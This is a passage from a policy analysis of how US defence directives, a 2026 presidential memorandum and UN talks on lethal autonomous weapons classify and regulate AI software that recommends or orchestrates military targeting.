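The argument is convincing for veto and standing permission. A simple drone that flies to whatever coordinates it receives does not select its targets, but the drone and the software that sends them may together attack something no person chose. It would be odd to call that combination semi-autonomous just because its two parts are in different places.

However, it doesn't show that software under genuine consent is autonomous. Bondar and Mande keep the words "without further intervention by a human operator" in their proposed definition, and they expect the software to operate without a person in the loop "soon". They want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now more than they want to restrict it, and they warn that indefinite caution has drawbacks too.

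Tan argues for updating the existing definitions, not replacing them. The update would clarify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined and which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Tan's position resembles the CSIS proposal in that Tan also expects autonomy to move from individual weapons into networks of connected platforms. Bondar and Mande propose an answer to a question that Tan wants the Pentagon to address.

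Tan's and CSIS's definitions differ more over systems that can do more than their users allow. Tan's example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, waits for an operator's decision before attacking. Tan treats the choice to let a weapon act alone as part of what makes it autonomous, so the Altius is semi-autonomous in practice. The CSIS definition covers any agent "capable of" selecting and engaging targets alone, which could include the Altius.

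Both approaches have drawbacks. Classifying systems by capability puts a closely supervised system in the same category as an unsupervised one, while classifying them by use lets a system change category when someone changes a setting. Blanchard and Bruun describe the American Patriot air defence system as having a manual mode, in which an operator orders each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. One solution would be to classify a system by the most autonomous mode that its users can switch on without new approval from their superiors. Auto-fire would then count if the crew could turn it on themselves, but not if it were locked.

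### Would a wider definition take in maps and databases?

The main objection to a wider definition of autonomous weapon systems is that almost everything in a headquarters contributes to attacks. A map with a misplaced bridge, a list of protected sites that omits a hospital and a spreadsheet that puts fuel at the wrong airfield can all help cause a death. If each counted as an autonomous weapon system, reviewers would have to examine thousands of routine tools and would have less time for dangerous ones.

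In the CSIS proposal, Bondar and Mande write that their definition would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that could include a program that plans fuel deliveries. The definition itself is much narrower because it requires a system to select and engage targets, which a map or a spreadsheet does not do.

A functional threshold can exclude such tools. Sari traces a similar idea to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which introduced the term "critical functions" to separate selecting and attacking targets from functions such as navigation and self-diagnosis. A threshold for orchestration software might require that the software both chooses the target or the weapon for a particular attack and can send the order to the weapon without a person relaying it.

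Maps, databases and fuel spreadsheets meet neither condition. A program that recommends a missile to an officer, who then telephones the battery, meets only the first. Software that acts unless a person vetoes it, or that acts under standing permission, meets both. Software that needs a person's consent also meets both if pressing "approve" sends the order directly to the launcher, unless the threshold excludes systems that wait for approval.

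The disagreement is over whether to add that exclusion. In a session reported by the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, Klaudia Klonowska distinguished decision-making systems from decision-support systems by whether the algorithm can connect data processing to the use of force. On this view, a system that can do so is a decision-making system, whatever role a person has. That would include the 20-second consent system, which a definition based on "without further intervention" would leave out.

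The connection test is harder to apply in a kill web, because the purpose of a kill web is to connect systems. A tool that only displays recommendations today might send orders to a battery after the next software update, so reviewers would have to reassess it whenever its connections changed. An armed force could also stay below the threshold by having an officer read coordinates aloud to the battery. This step would add delay but no judgement if the officer had no time to check the target.

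A threshold based only on what the software does cannot separate a careful approval from a hurried one, because the software may be identical in both cases. The difference depends on how much time and information the person approving has, and how many other decisions are waiting. A definition that included all of these factors would be hard to apply when a force buys the software, since nobody yet knows how busy its users will be.

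Conn observes that autonomy does not determine whether a system is a problem. Route planning for a robot is autonomous and mostly uncontroversial, while the use of facial recognition to identify human targets is deeply controversial. Rules can therefore govern how people use a decision aid without declaring it a weapon. A brigade could require its staff to review the images for at least a minute before any attack on a suspected launcher, whether or not its software counted as autonomous.

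## How does DoD Directive 3000.09 treat software that recommends?

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, software that recommends targets can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, which must meet design and testing rules but doesn't need approval from the department's most senior officials. If the software stands alone, the directive may not apply to it. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though it is commonly believed to.

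The directive is an internal order that binds the department's forces and staff, and the department can rewrite it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update due in early September. No published update had been found by 2 December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

### The 2012 and 2023 definitions

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, described one aim of the rewrite as "clarifying the language", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023).

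| Term | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a "human operator" | The same, but with "operator" |
| Supervised autonomous weapon system | "Human-supervised": an autonomous system whose operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | The same, but "operator-supervised" |
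| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected | The same, but with "operator" |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class or type of target |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target "for engagement" |

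Dropping the word "human" changed little, because both versions of the directive define an operator as a person. The definition of a supervised system has more practical effect. Under it, a system that gives a person only a veto counts as an autonomous weapon system, however closely that person watches.

In the previous section, a commander authorised attacks on any launcher in a ten-kilometre square until noon. A weapon system that acts on that permission is autonomous under the directive, because "any launcher" is a class of target and not a specific target group as defined in 2023. The directive's glossary expressly excludes broad classes from that definition, while Tan's article for Just Security infers from the directive's examples that they probably don't qualify. The definition doesn't resolve Tan's harder case of a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

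The new wording on target selection could matter more for software that recommends. A "determination" that something is to be engaged sounds like a decision, whereas an "identification" may come before one. If a program finds the launcher in a sensor feed and proposes an attack, it has arguably identified a target for engagement before any officer has made a decision. Read on its own, the 2023 wording could therefore mean that the program selects the target.

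The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system allows software to identify potential targets and cue them to operators, provided that the operator retains control over "the decision to select" them. The better reading is that a recommendation becomes a selection only when an operator accepts it. But the directive doesn't say what an operator must know, or how much time they must have, for that control to be real.

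### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule in both versions is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with a weapon's operating environment.

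This flexibility is reasonable because one fixed rule would not suit both the crew of a ship under missile attack, who may have seconds to respond, and the planners of a strike on a bridge, who may have a week. But the standard has no minimum. The definition does not settle whether an officer with 20 seconds to approve a plan that takes a minute to check has an appropriate level of judgement.

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon system's interface to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give transparent feedback on the system's status. The 2023 version adds that this feedback could include which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. It also requires that "relevant personnel" be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and data behind the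 system.

These rules would help the officer choosing between the missile and the bomb in the launcher example. A screen that showed only the scores 0.67 and 0.555 would be hard to reconcile with the rules, because it would not show how heavily the software had weighted civilian harm. But "relevant personnel" might mean the engineers, in which case the officer might still see only the scores.

### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

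Both versions of the directive define a category of weapons that engage targets without further human action and set out how the department may approve them, though some don't need special approval. Neither version contains the phrase "human in the loop".

The human judgement the directive requires can come well before an attack. Before development begins, senior officials must verify that a design allows appropriate human judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The 2012 version of this requirement did not refer to planning. A commander could satisfy the 2023 wording by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon, without seeing the particular target it hits. This is close to the Dutch "wider loop" view of human control.

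The directive permits offensive, fully autonomous weapons if the right officials approve them, but it doesn't list what they have approved. Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any such weapon, but the text doesn't establish that. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the review to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review is a serious obstacle.

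### The senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

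Besides human judgement, the officials check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a check on whether the weapon's design and planned use, including its logic for selecting and engaging targets, account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, the officials also look at operator training, the interface, the legal review, the results of realistic tests and plans to monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings. A substantial later change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can require a new review.

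Most of these would be sensible questions to ask about orchestration software. Whether anyone has to ask them depends partly on four exemptions from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapon systems with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they select and engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
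- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel

The first exemption partly settles how to classify a weapon with several modes. A system with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous for review, so it can't avoid it merely because its crew usually approves each shot. An air defence battery with an automatic mode may still be exempt under the second exemption.

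The second exemption also covers some kill webs. The 2012 version allowed supervised systems to defend crewed bases and platforms, but the 2023 version expressly includes "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. A network of radars, software and launchers could intercept incoming missiles without senior review while its operators held a veto. It would need that review to attack the mobile launcher that fired them, even if the operators held the same veto.

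An exempt system must still follow the rest of the directive. Acquisition guidance must require a record of why the system is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive their review. Under the 2012 version of the directive, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception, but this probably doesn't loosen the rules significantly, because the armed services have a separate duty to review the legality of the weapons they acquire or modify, and a waiver doesn't remove that duty. A waiver can remove the senior officials' check that the legal review has taken place. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to announce one.

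### Recommendation software inside a weapon system

Some recommendation software is clearly part of a weapon system. A computer built into a missile battery, for example, might detect aircraft and suggest which one to shoot at. The battery is semi-autonomous if the crew chooses the target.

Under the directive, a battery can remain semi-autonomous while its software acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the crew, prioritizes selected targets, decides when to fire and guides the missile to its target. This list is not exhaustive, but an operator must keep control over the decision to select the target.

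That condition concerns only the target, so the choice of weapon does not affect the classification. In the launcher example, the missile was expected to cause 3 civilian casualties and the bomb 0.5, a sixfold difference. Even if the software always chose the missile, the system would remain semi-autonomous as long as an officer had selected the launcher as the target.

The list also covers ranking more narrowly than it first appears to, because it refers to prioritising "selected targets", meaning targets that an operator has already chosen. Ranking 50 candidates that nobody has chosen is closer to cueing potential targets, which the directive also permits. However, an officer who has time for only three candidates will never consider the other 47.

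The table below applies these definitions to the four arrangements in the crane-lorry example, assuming that the software and the weapon form one system.

| Arrangement | Category | Senior review for an attack on a launcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Consent | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Standing permission | Autonomous | Yes |

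The directive's categories depend on who has to act before the weapon fires, not on whether that person could have noticed the mistake. The 20-second consent system therefore does not need senior review, but the five-minute veto system does, even though it was the only one that gave the officer a real chance to save the lorry.

Veto systems deserve extra scrutiny because they attack if the operator is asleep or cut off. The design rules still apply to the consent system, so a tester or lawyer could object that 20 seconds is too short for an informed decision. But the objection would have to come through the ordinary process for buying weapons, where the directive gives nobody the specific job of approving the level of human judgement.

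### Recommendation software outside a weapon system

The 2023 version ends its list of exclusions with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The 2012 version excluded several specific categories, such as mines and unarmed, uncrewed platforms, but had no such general exclusion. The addition may only make explicit what the directive's title already implied. It sensibly keeps cargo robots and maintenance programs out of a weapons review, but it may also keep out targeting software.

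How the directive treats software that recommends depends largely on the meaning of "weapon system", which the directive leaves to the DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms. The dictionary's long-standing definition covers one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. This suggests asking whether the weapon could fight without the software. A howitzer battery can take its targets by radio from a human staff, so a program that recommends targets to the staff is probably not part of the battery. A drone that can fly only where the program sends it is tied much more closely to the program. The same program could therefore be part of one weapon system and not another.

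If the software is outside the directive's scope, the rules on interfaces, testing and senior review don't apply to it. An engineer could then lower the weight on civilian harm in the launcher example from 0.15 to 0.05, which moves the missile ahead of the bomb, and the directive would not require anyone to test or approve the change.

The 2023 version of the directive requires "rigorous" testing of AI inside weapon systems, and testers must confirm that people can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. The gap in the directive's coverage of AI is therefore narrower than some accounts suggest. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it, which may be true of stand-alone AI.

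Two proposals would bring more software within the directive. CSIS would treat the AI-enabled kill chain itself as a weapon system. Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the planned update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapon systems, semi-autonomous weapon systems or targeting recommendation tools. By naming the tools separately, he addresses the harm they might cause without arguing over whether they are weapons.

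### One tool and fifteen weapons

An orchestration tool is hard to classify under the directive because it may be connected to many weapons without being part of any of them. The brigade's network in the launcher example had 12 sensors, 4 relays and 15 weapons. Suppose its tool can send orders directly to all 15 weapons.

One approach is to treat the tool and the weapons as a single weapon system. If an officer selects every target, the whole system is semi-autonomous and the design rules apply to the tool's screen. If the tool acts unless someone vetoes the attack, the system needs senior review before it can attack launchers. This approach scrutinizes the point where choices are made, but it works poorly for a changing network. Adding one weapon creates another 48 possible chains (12 × 4), and the next software update may alter how the tool ranks all of them. Officials would have to either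 review the system repeatedly or approve combinations that nobody had tested.

The other approach is to review the 15 weapons separately and not treat the tool as a weapon system. If an officer selects each target, a missile that flies to the coordinates it receives is clearly semi-autonomous. Under veto or standing permission, however, the tool and the missile together select and engage a target that no operator has selected. A reviewer who looks at either one separately could miss this, because the missile doesn't choose its target and the tool, which does, isn't considered a weapon.

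A provision for combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field of warfare, narrows this gap. They must ensure that forces get specific approval before using or modifying weapon systems in ways that fall outside the exemptions. The missile is exempt from senior review because it engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is no longer true once the tool selects them. On this reading, the brigade needs senior approval to use the missile under standing permission, even if the tool itself is not a weapon system.

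That is the better reading, because the exemptions depend on how forces intend to use a weapon as well as how it was built. But it relies on someone at the headquarters noticing that a change in the tool's settings has put 15 weapons in a different category. The directive has a working group that advises on whether a system needs senior review, but it lists only the military departments, Special Operations Command and certain defence agencies as able to ask for that advice, which leaves out the other combatant commands.

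The provision has no effect when an officer must consent to each plan. Under the directive's categories, an officer who approves a plan every 20 seconds has still selected every target, and the tool that wrote the plans may remain outside the directive.

### Other rules that apply to the tool

The law of war, the rules of engagement and targeting doctrine apply to an attack whether or not the directive covers the software used to plan it. Under targeting doctrine, a staff checks the target against the commander's guidance and the list of protected objects, estimates collateral damage and obtains approval. All three govern the people who plan and order the attack, but they don't generally require a programmer to show a commander how the software calculated a score. The software may also produce the collateral damage estimate that the staff is supposed to check.

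The Pentagon's AI ethical principles apply more directly. The secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020 for the department's AI generally, and the Department of Defense repeats them in the directive:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
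- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with data sources and methods that they can audit.
- Reliable: the AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within them.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Traceability would give a commander a reason to ask for the weight given to civilian harm, and reliability would count against using a tool designed for trucks to find launchers. But the principles again use the word "appropriate", and the directive sets no procedure for approving software outside a weapon against them. They also apply only to AI. A defence official pointed out in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) that some autonomous weapons will not use AI, and some decision aids won't either. The scoring formula in the launcher example is ordinary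 arithmetic, so a contractor could argue that the principles don't cover it.

Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 adds a duty to assess AI models, whether or not they are part of a weapon. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, the act provides for a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses and department-wide guidelines for buying future ones. The duty could cover the model behind a recommendation tool even if the tool falls outside Directive 3000.09. However, a model that passes an assessment may still be part of a badly designed tool, because the software around it supplies the list of options, the deadline and the approval button.

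### The 2026 order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the "Secretary of War" to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and called for a review every year afterwards. (The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025.) The memorandum also rescinded the earlier National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance.

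Under the brief instructions for the update, the department must adopt AI deliberately, its AI systems must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the new text must fit the rest of the memorandum. The term "AI systems" is broader than "weapon systems", and the memorandum's statutory definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations. The department could therefore extend the directive to orchestration software, but the instructions don't clearly require this.

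Other parts of the White House memorandum would affect such software in any case. It requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but a system could count as controllable if people only watched the results of its attacks and corrected it afterwards. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which leaves no obvious place for an AI agent. Its passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for meeting a set of obligations, but the ones it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and none mentions mistaken strikes.

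In his letter, Gallego objected to the pace and questioned whether the department could analyse the risks to American troops within 90 days, particularly while following the memorandum's instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He warned that enemies might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems, and that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an accident. He asked for answers by 26 June.

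There is no public sign that the department finished the update on time. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, dates the directive 25 January 2023, but the latest change recorded there is from 10 June 2026, only five days after Trump's order. News coverage is better evidence, and up to 2 December it did not report a published replacement. The department may have completed one without releasing it. Some of the new rules may also be secret, because the memorandum called for a classified annex within the same 90 days.

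Congress could also limit the department's freedom to loosen the directive at the next yearly review. A Senate committee approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). LawAI describes provisions on autonomous weapons policy and AI procurement in the drafts of that year's defence act, which were still under negotiation when it wrote. The provisions would bind the department only if they became law.

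### Limits set by suppliers

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon can set its own limits on how customers use it, and those limits may cover a recommendation tool that the directive doesn't. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other issues, and the dispute led to a legal battle.

NSPM-11 reduces suppliers' power to impose such limits. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*,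 treat this termination requirement as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use, and note that many people see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

The government is reasonably concerned that a supplier could switch off a tool during an attack, while a commander is relying on it to coordinate air defences. It is also odd for a private company to decide how a country uses force. But if the directive doesn't cover stand-alone targeting software, a supplier's terms may be one of the few written limits on what that software does. The memorandum weakens those terms before the department has published anything to replace them.

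### A new command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who would have to apply the directive. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

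*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. The command's mission includes working with industry to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The memo states that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

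Under the 2023 directive, by contrast, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies design and test weapon systems, arrange the legal reviews and submit autonomous weapons for senior approval. Combatant commands use the weapons as approved. The new command would apparently do some of both, as Special Operations Command already does, but the directive doesn't name it among the organisations that must test weapons and submit them for approval. It would still need senior approval for a new autonomous weapon, because that rule applies whoever builds it. Unless the updated directive or a separate order assigns the other duties, it will be unclear who must test a tool that the command develops, connects to its own drones and uses in combat.

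## Do international rules and other states' policies cover such software?

No international agreement deals specifically with software that recommends targets or plans of attack. The most advanced talks concern lethal autonomous weapon systems, and their working definition leaves out software that can only make suggestions to a person. Several declarations on military AI are broad enough to cover such software, but none is binding, and neither the United States nor China signed the latest one. The law of armed conflict still applies to any attack that follows a recommendation.

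### The working definition of an autonomous weapon

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE) worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

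The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of technological components and at least one weapon. Together they must be able to identify a target, choose it and attack it with no operator stepping in to do any of those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the target's parameters.

This wording fits a kill web fairly well because the parts of a combination can be in different places. In the launcher example, the brigade's tool and a missile that flies to coordinates from the tool could together be an autonomous weapon system. The tool alone could not qualify because the combination must include a weapon.

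Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained the final wording on 4 September 2026, a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function.

That test has an odd result for software under consent. Suppose an officer approves every plan, but a change of settings would let the tool order the missile to fire without that approval. Under in den Bosch's interpretation, the tool and the missile could already count as an autonomous weapon system. A tool with no means of sending the order falls outside the definition, even if the officer has only 20 seconds to decide and approves everything.

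In den Bosch also distinguished, much as the Pentagon's directive does, between a particular formation that the staff have picked out and a whole class of targets. The commander who authorises attacks on any launcher in a square until noon is therefore using an autonomous weapon system under either definition.

### What the final text left out

Even the December draft, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", did not require a person to approve each engagement. States could exercise that judgement and control largely beforehand, by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The draft also called for states to provide understandable interfaces and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

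A later provision came closer to regulating recommendations, as it would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had the provision removed during nearly 15 hours of revisions on the last day.

The loss of the provision matters less than it might seem, because the whole document concerns weapons that can attack without human intervention. The provision would probably not have helped an officer who had to approve each strike with no time to check it, though it might have applied to a force that let AI compile a list of targets and then sent autonomous drones to attack them.

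The final text also dropped the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how these weapons work. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, describes the argument. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative replied with definitions, including that traceability means recording, keeping and being able to reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that a system that learns cannot be expected to be absolutely predictable, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability.

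Nottingham's definition would also suit decision aids, since it describes the record a commander needs to find out why software dropped an option. The Pentagon's AI principles already call for traceable and reliable systems, so the United States can't base its position on the claim that such requirements are unworkable.

Delegations also disagreed over whether to require "human judgement and control", as the June 2026 draft did, or "control and human judgement", the word order that in den Bosch used when presenting the final report. Portugal and Pakistan were among those worried that the second version would allow a machine to exercise control.

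In 2025 Pakistan proposed a way to distinguish judgement from control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether feasible precautions have been taken. Control means being able to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or changing the attack. By this standard, an officer with 20 seconds and a "reject" button has some control but little opportunity for judgement. The distinction would be a good basis for a rule on decision aids, though Pakistan proposed it for autonomous weapons.

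### The November 2026 review conference

Treaty supporters still thought the weakened text was good enough to start from. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation and urged states to begin negotiations at the Convention's review conference in November. By the middle of the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

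The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and that states will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

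In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

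The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. It lets the talks continue, and the experts could put human review of AI-identified targets back into the text. But the new mandate still requires consensus, so the states that removed the provision in September can block it again.

### Broader declarations on military AI

Other initiatives cover military AI as a whole, which includes software that ranks targets for a staff. According to SIPRI, interest in this wider subject began growing in 2023, with work in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits.

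| Instrument | Covers software that only recommends? | Binding? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's text on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | No | No | Consensus |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Yes | No | Large majority; Russia and North Korea voted against |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia |
| REAIM's Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Yes | No | 35 of 85 participating countries, but not the US or China |

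The General Assembly resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use. A second resolution a year later arranged informal discussions in Geneva during 2026. Neither resolution sets a standard for how much a commander should know about a recommendation or how long they should have to consider it.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more practical. Endorsing states agree to train personnel to understand the limits of AI systems and reduce automation bias, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and make systems auditable. American officials explained that "military AI" included decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states would therefore be expected to train a brigade's officers on the tool's scores, but each state would judge whether its training was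 good enough.

Support for the REAIM summits has fallen. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that China endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024, which more than 60 countries signed, including the United States. The Blueprint called for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures on judgement and control over the use of force. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was meant to turn such principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Countries may have found practical commitments harder to accept than principles, but the change of government in Washington is at least as likely to explain the American withdrawal.

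SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI. This matters for recommendation software because the talks that might one day produce binding rules are about weapons, while the forums that discuss decision aids have so far produced only voluntary commitments.

### Must a person approve each engagement?

Britain, China and Türkiye all endorse some form of human control over weapons, but none of them insists that a person approve each engagement.

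In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. A commander's standing permission could meet the British test if the limits were tight enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that at a meeting in September 2026, Britain welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

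China's position sounds stricter but may permit more. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any real weapons. It would not cover software that gives an officer five minutes to veto an attack, because the officer can stop it.

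Türkiye, a NATO member and a large drone exporter, addressed the point most directly. It told the expert group on 4 September that references to control and human judgement should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that autonomous functions could operate within parameters a person had authorised earlier, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

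Russia would leave more to governments. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form and method of that control. A state could then describe consent, veto or standing permission as human control.

Those who want the strictest international rules focus mainly on autonomous weapons rather than on software that recommends strikes to people. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. If an officer approved a strike on a person because software had recommended it, the ban would not apply, because the officer would not be using an autonomous weapon under this proposal.

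### Why states resist rules for decision aids

The strongest objection to a treaty on decision aids is that they are hard to define. The expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons, and its members still disagree about what the result means. A treaty on decision aids would also have to distinguish targeting tools from maps and fuel spreadsheets.

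Supporters of wider rules can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating what people do with the software. The deleted provision on reviewing targets, for example, placed a duty on the people who attack. A version for decision aids could apply to any target that software had nominated, whether the program used machine learning or simple arithmetic. States would still have to agree on what counts as a review, since an officer who glances at a target on a screen for two seconds has arguably reviewed it.

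The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. If an enemy learned that the brigade's tool treated one expected civilian casualty as equal to 7.5 minutes of delay, it could park its launchers beside blocks of flats, where the tool would rank a quick strike low. Türkiye therefore wanted the record to show that the expert group's report did not require states to share source code or training data.

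But a duty to keep records doesn't require a state to publish them. Italy argued in the September talks that traceability and explainability help those responsible for a system to find its biases and prevent unintended engagements. A force's own lawyers and commanders could use the records for this without showing them to any foreign government. Verification is the harder problem, because inspectors can't check a software setting as easily as they can count missiles. Even if they confirmed that a brigade's software gives an officer a minute to check each target, the brigade could change the setting after they left.

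Military advantage is probably the main reason for resistance. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, finds that innovation, military advantage and great-power status appear to come first in the debate over autonomous weapons. Decision aids are even harder to give up because armed forces already depend on them. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons have a humanitarian benefit, which is more plausible for software that could show a commander a safer option the staff had missed.

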